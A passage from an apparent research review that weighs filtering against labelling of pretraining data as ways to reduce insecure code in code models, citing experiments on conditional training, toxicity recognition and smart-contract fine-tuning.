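Xia and Alalfi saved each function to a temporary file and ran Bandit on that file alone, so their filter couldn't have distinguished these cases. Scanning whole projects would help, but the scanner would also need the rules for who is allowed to see what, which are seldom written down in the code. Deleting all functions of this kind isn't a solution either, because most web applications need them. Labelling has the same problem, and it also marks the vulnerable version as good.

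### An early test of labelling

Korbak, Shi and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on labelling in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They tried to reduce toxic text, leaks of personal data and poor Python style in models that were tiny by current standards. For the style task, they trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 1.5 million Python files and used an automatic checker to find breaches of PEP 8, the Python style guide.

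In conditional training, as they call the labelling method, every line $x_i$ gets a marker $c_i$ in front of it. The marker means "good" if the checker found no breach on that line and "bad" if it did. The model then learns to predict markers and code together:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log P(c_i, x_i \mid c_1, x_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}, x_{i-1})$$

The researchers generated code by starting with the "good" marker, blocking the "bad" one so that the model couldn't switch to it, and deleting the markers afterwards. They left 1% of the training lines unmarked, which helped the model handle ordinary text.

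They compared labelling with several other methods, including filtering, which dropped the files with the most breaches per character. The filtered model was trained on the remaining files several times to keep the total amount of training the same. On Python style, filtering beat labelling and every other method.

The effect on general ability is less clear because two measures gave conflicting results. Filtering did the most harm when judged by how far a model's predictions differed from those of Codex. On HumanEval, however, only filtering matched ordinary training, and only when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Labelling did no better there than filtering or two of the other methods. The paper's overall conclusion that labelling offers the best compromise therefore rests more on the toxicity and personal data tasks than on code.

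Style is also an easy case. The checker defines what counts as a style violation, so its labels are almost perfect, and the researchers used the same checker to score the output. No tool can label vulnerabilities that reliably, and the experiment didn't test bugs or vulnerabilities.

### Labelling from the start or correcting afterwards

Korbak and colleagues also asked whether a model could catch up if the correction came later. They took models that had gone through 50% or 90% of ordinary training and used the preference scores only for the remainder. Labelling from the start gave better results on all three tasks, but they report a clear gap only for toxicity and personal data. On personal data, the models' scores (lower is better) were:

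| When the correction began | Score |
|---|---|
| From the start | 0.0013 |
| After 50% of training | 0.0018 |
| After 90% of training | 0.0023 |

The comparison favours late correction in one respect, since even 10% of training is far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning. But models given the markers late got worse for the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter correction period, so part of the gap may come from the switch itself.

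When a reader of the LessWrong post *pretraining language models with human preferences* asked whether models with billions of parameters would behave differently, the reply was "We're not sure." Later work suggests that labelling works at that size. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 844 kinds of label instead of two. The labels enter through a separate channel that the model's text input can't alter. The model's output still matched the labels under adversarial prompts that defeated the usual steering methods on similar models.

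This matters for context copying. Castillo and colleagues point out that an ordinary model has to infer from the context what kind of text it is continuing, so whoever writes the context controls the answer. A model that saw three pasted queries in a file would, in the earlier example, paste the next one 55% of the time. With a "good" label from an analyser that misses a fifth of pasted queries, the rate would be

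$$\frac{0.55 \times 0.2}{0.55 \times 0.2 + 0.45} \approx 20\%$$

In a file with three safe queries, it would be about 2%. The label helps a great deal, but the surrounding code still matters as long as some flaws are mislabeled. This is only a calculation, since Castillo and colleagues trained their model on educational web pages and didn't test it on insecure code.

They also note that labelling has a practical weakness because developers must choose the labels before training. If a new type of vulnerability becomes important later, a model with only "good" and "bad" markers needs retraining. Their wide range of labels is meant to avoid this. It is also unclear what happens when nobody supplies a label, which *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) set out to study.

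Research on filtering supports the idea that prevention lasts longer than correction. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, over ten times as much as models corrected with existing methods. Neither they nor Rathi and Radford saw a noticeable loss in unrelated subjects, although Korbak and colleagues had warned that removing all undesirable text would severely damage a model's abilities. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective as models grew. An unfiltered model could match the medical ability of their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with a 7,000th of the computation.

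These results probably don't carry over well to insecure code. A model has to know virology to explain it, but it can write a query vulnerable to SQL injection without having learned about the attack, because it only needs to join two strings, which it learns from harmless code. For the same reason, a few insecure examples in later fine-tuning could easily make the model write insecure code again. Many vulnerabilities are also missing checks, and a model is more likely to leave out a check if it hasn't learned about the vulnerability the check prevents.

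### Does a model have to see flaws to recognise them?

If a model never sees vulnerable code, it may be worse at finding vulnerabilities in review. The clearest evidence comes from research on toxic text. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1-billion-parameter model, replacing about 5% of the data with Reddit discussions that contained toxic comments. They measured how much toxic text each version of the model wrote and how well a simple classifier could detect toxicity from its activations.

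The version that saw no Reddit data wrote the least toxic text but was worst at recognising toxicity. Ordinary training on the toxic comments improved recognition but made the output much more toxic. Adding only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so the improvement seemed to require toxic examples. The best compromise was to let the model see the toxic words without training it to produce them. That version recognised toxicity better than the ordinarily trained one and wrote far less of it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues object to labelling because it still teaches the model the bad output, which anyone with its weights might bring out.

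*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues for keeping more of the toxic data. The resulting models were more toxic at first but easier to correct afterwards, with less damage to their other abilities.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite in medicine. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. The difference may be that a model can recognise a question about a drug as medical even if it can't answer it. The safe and pasted lookups are about the same subject and differ by a few characters, so telling them apart takes some understanding of what goes wrong. Vulnerable code seems closer to toxic text than to medical questions in this way, and harder to recognise than either.

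There is little direct evidence from code. The experiments that trained models on cleaned functions measured what the models wrote, not whether they had become worse at finding flaws. In *CodeBC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the value of flawed examples. They fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B to write smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, using 1,782 contracts labelled secure and 5,785 labelled vulnerable. They report that the vulnerability rate fell from 62% to 26%, and attribute the drop to the model's exposure to vulnerable code. But only 44% of the original model's contracts compiled, and the analyser can't check the others, so the 62% must include contracts that didn't compile. The last column below, calculated from the other two, excludes those contracts.

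| Training | Compiled | Compiled with no flaw found | Flawless share of compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 40.5% | 92% |
| Secure contracts only | 51.7% | 47.8% | 92% |
| Labelled contracts of both kinds | 77.1% | 68.8% | 89% |
| All training stages | 86.8% | 78.6% | 90% |

The model learned to write contracts that compile, but they were no safer than before. The comparison between secure and labelled contracts is uneven, because the secure-only version was trained on fewer contracts and was trained to fill gaps instead of following instructions. After training to detect vulnerabilities, the model caught 52% of 141 flawed contracts. The test included no sound contracts, so a model that flagged contracts at random half the time would have scored about the same.

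Seeing flawed code isn't enough to make a model good at finding it. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) asked several code models directly whether code was vulnerable. They did poorly, larger models were not clearly better, and some tended to classify the code as secure. Models like these learn from public code that contains flaws, but ordinary training rarely labels the flawed parts.

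Developers may therefore be able to remove most vulnerable code without losing much. The useful examples are probably those that come with an explanation, such as security advisories, tutorials and fixes that show the code before and after. A filter could keep these and remove the unexplained flaws. O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use the removed knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, which suggests that a model that hadn't learned about a weakness could use a reviewer's description of it. The same ability would let a model trained on clean code copy a flaw from the project it is editing. A fair test would be to train the same code model with and without the flagged code, then measure how many flaws it writes and how many it finds.

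### What developers say they do

Published accounts of open code models contain little about insecure code. BigCode, for example, describes how it filtered The Stack v2 but mentions no search for accidental vulnerabilities. Filtering for other purposes is common. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers filter some data as part of their safety work, and Wang, Finlayson and colleagues note that the makers of Llama and Gemma remove toxic text without publishing their exact criteria.

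*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* recommends auditing training corpora and removing code with known vulnerabilities. Jahanshahi and Mockus likewise want developers to exclude problematic code or at least flag it as high risk. Little published evidence shows how much this would help. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviewed 124 studies that trained models to write better code and found that many improved the quality of the training data but measured only whether the generated programs worked.
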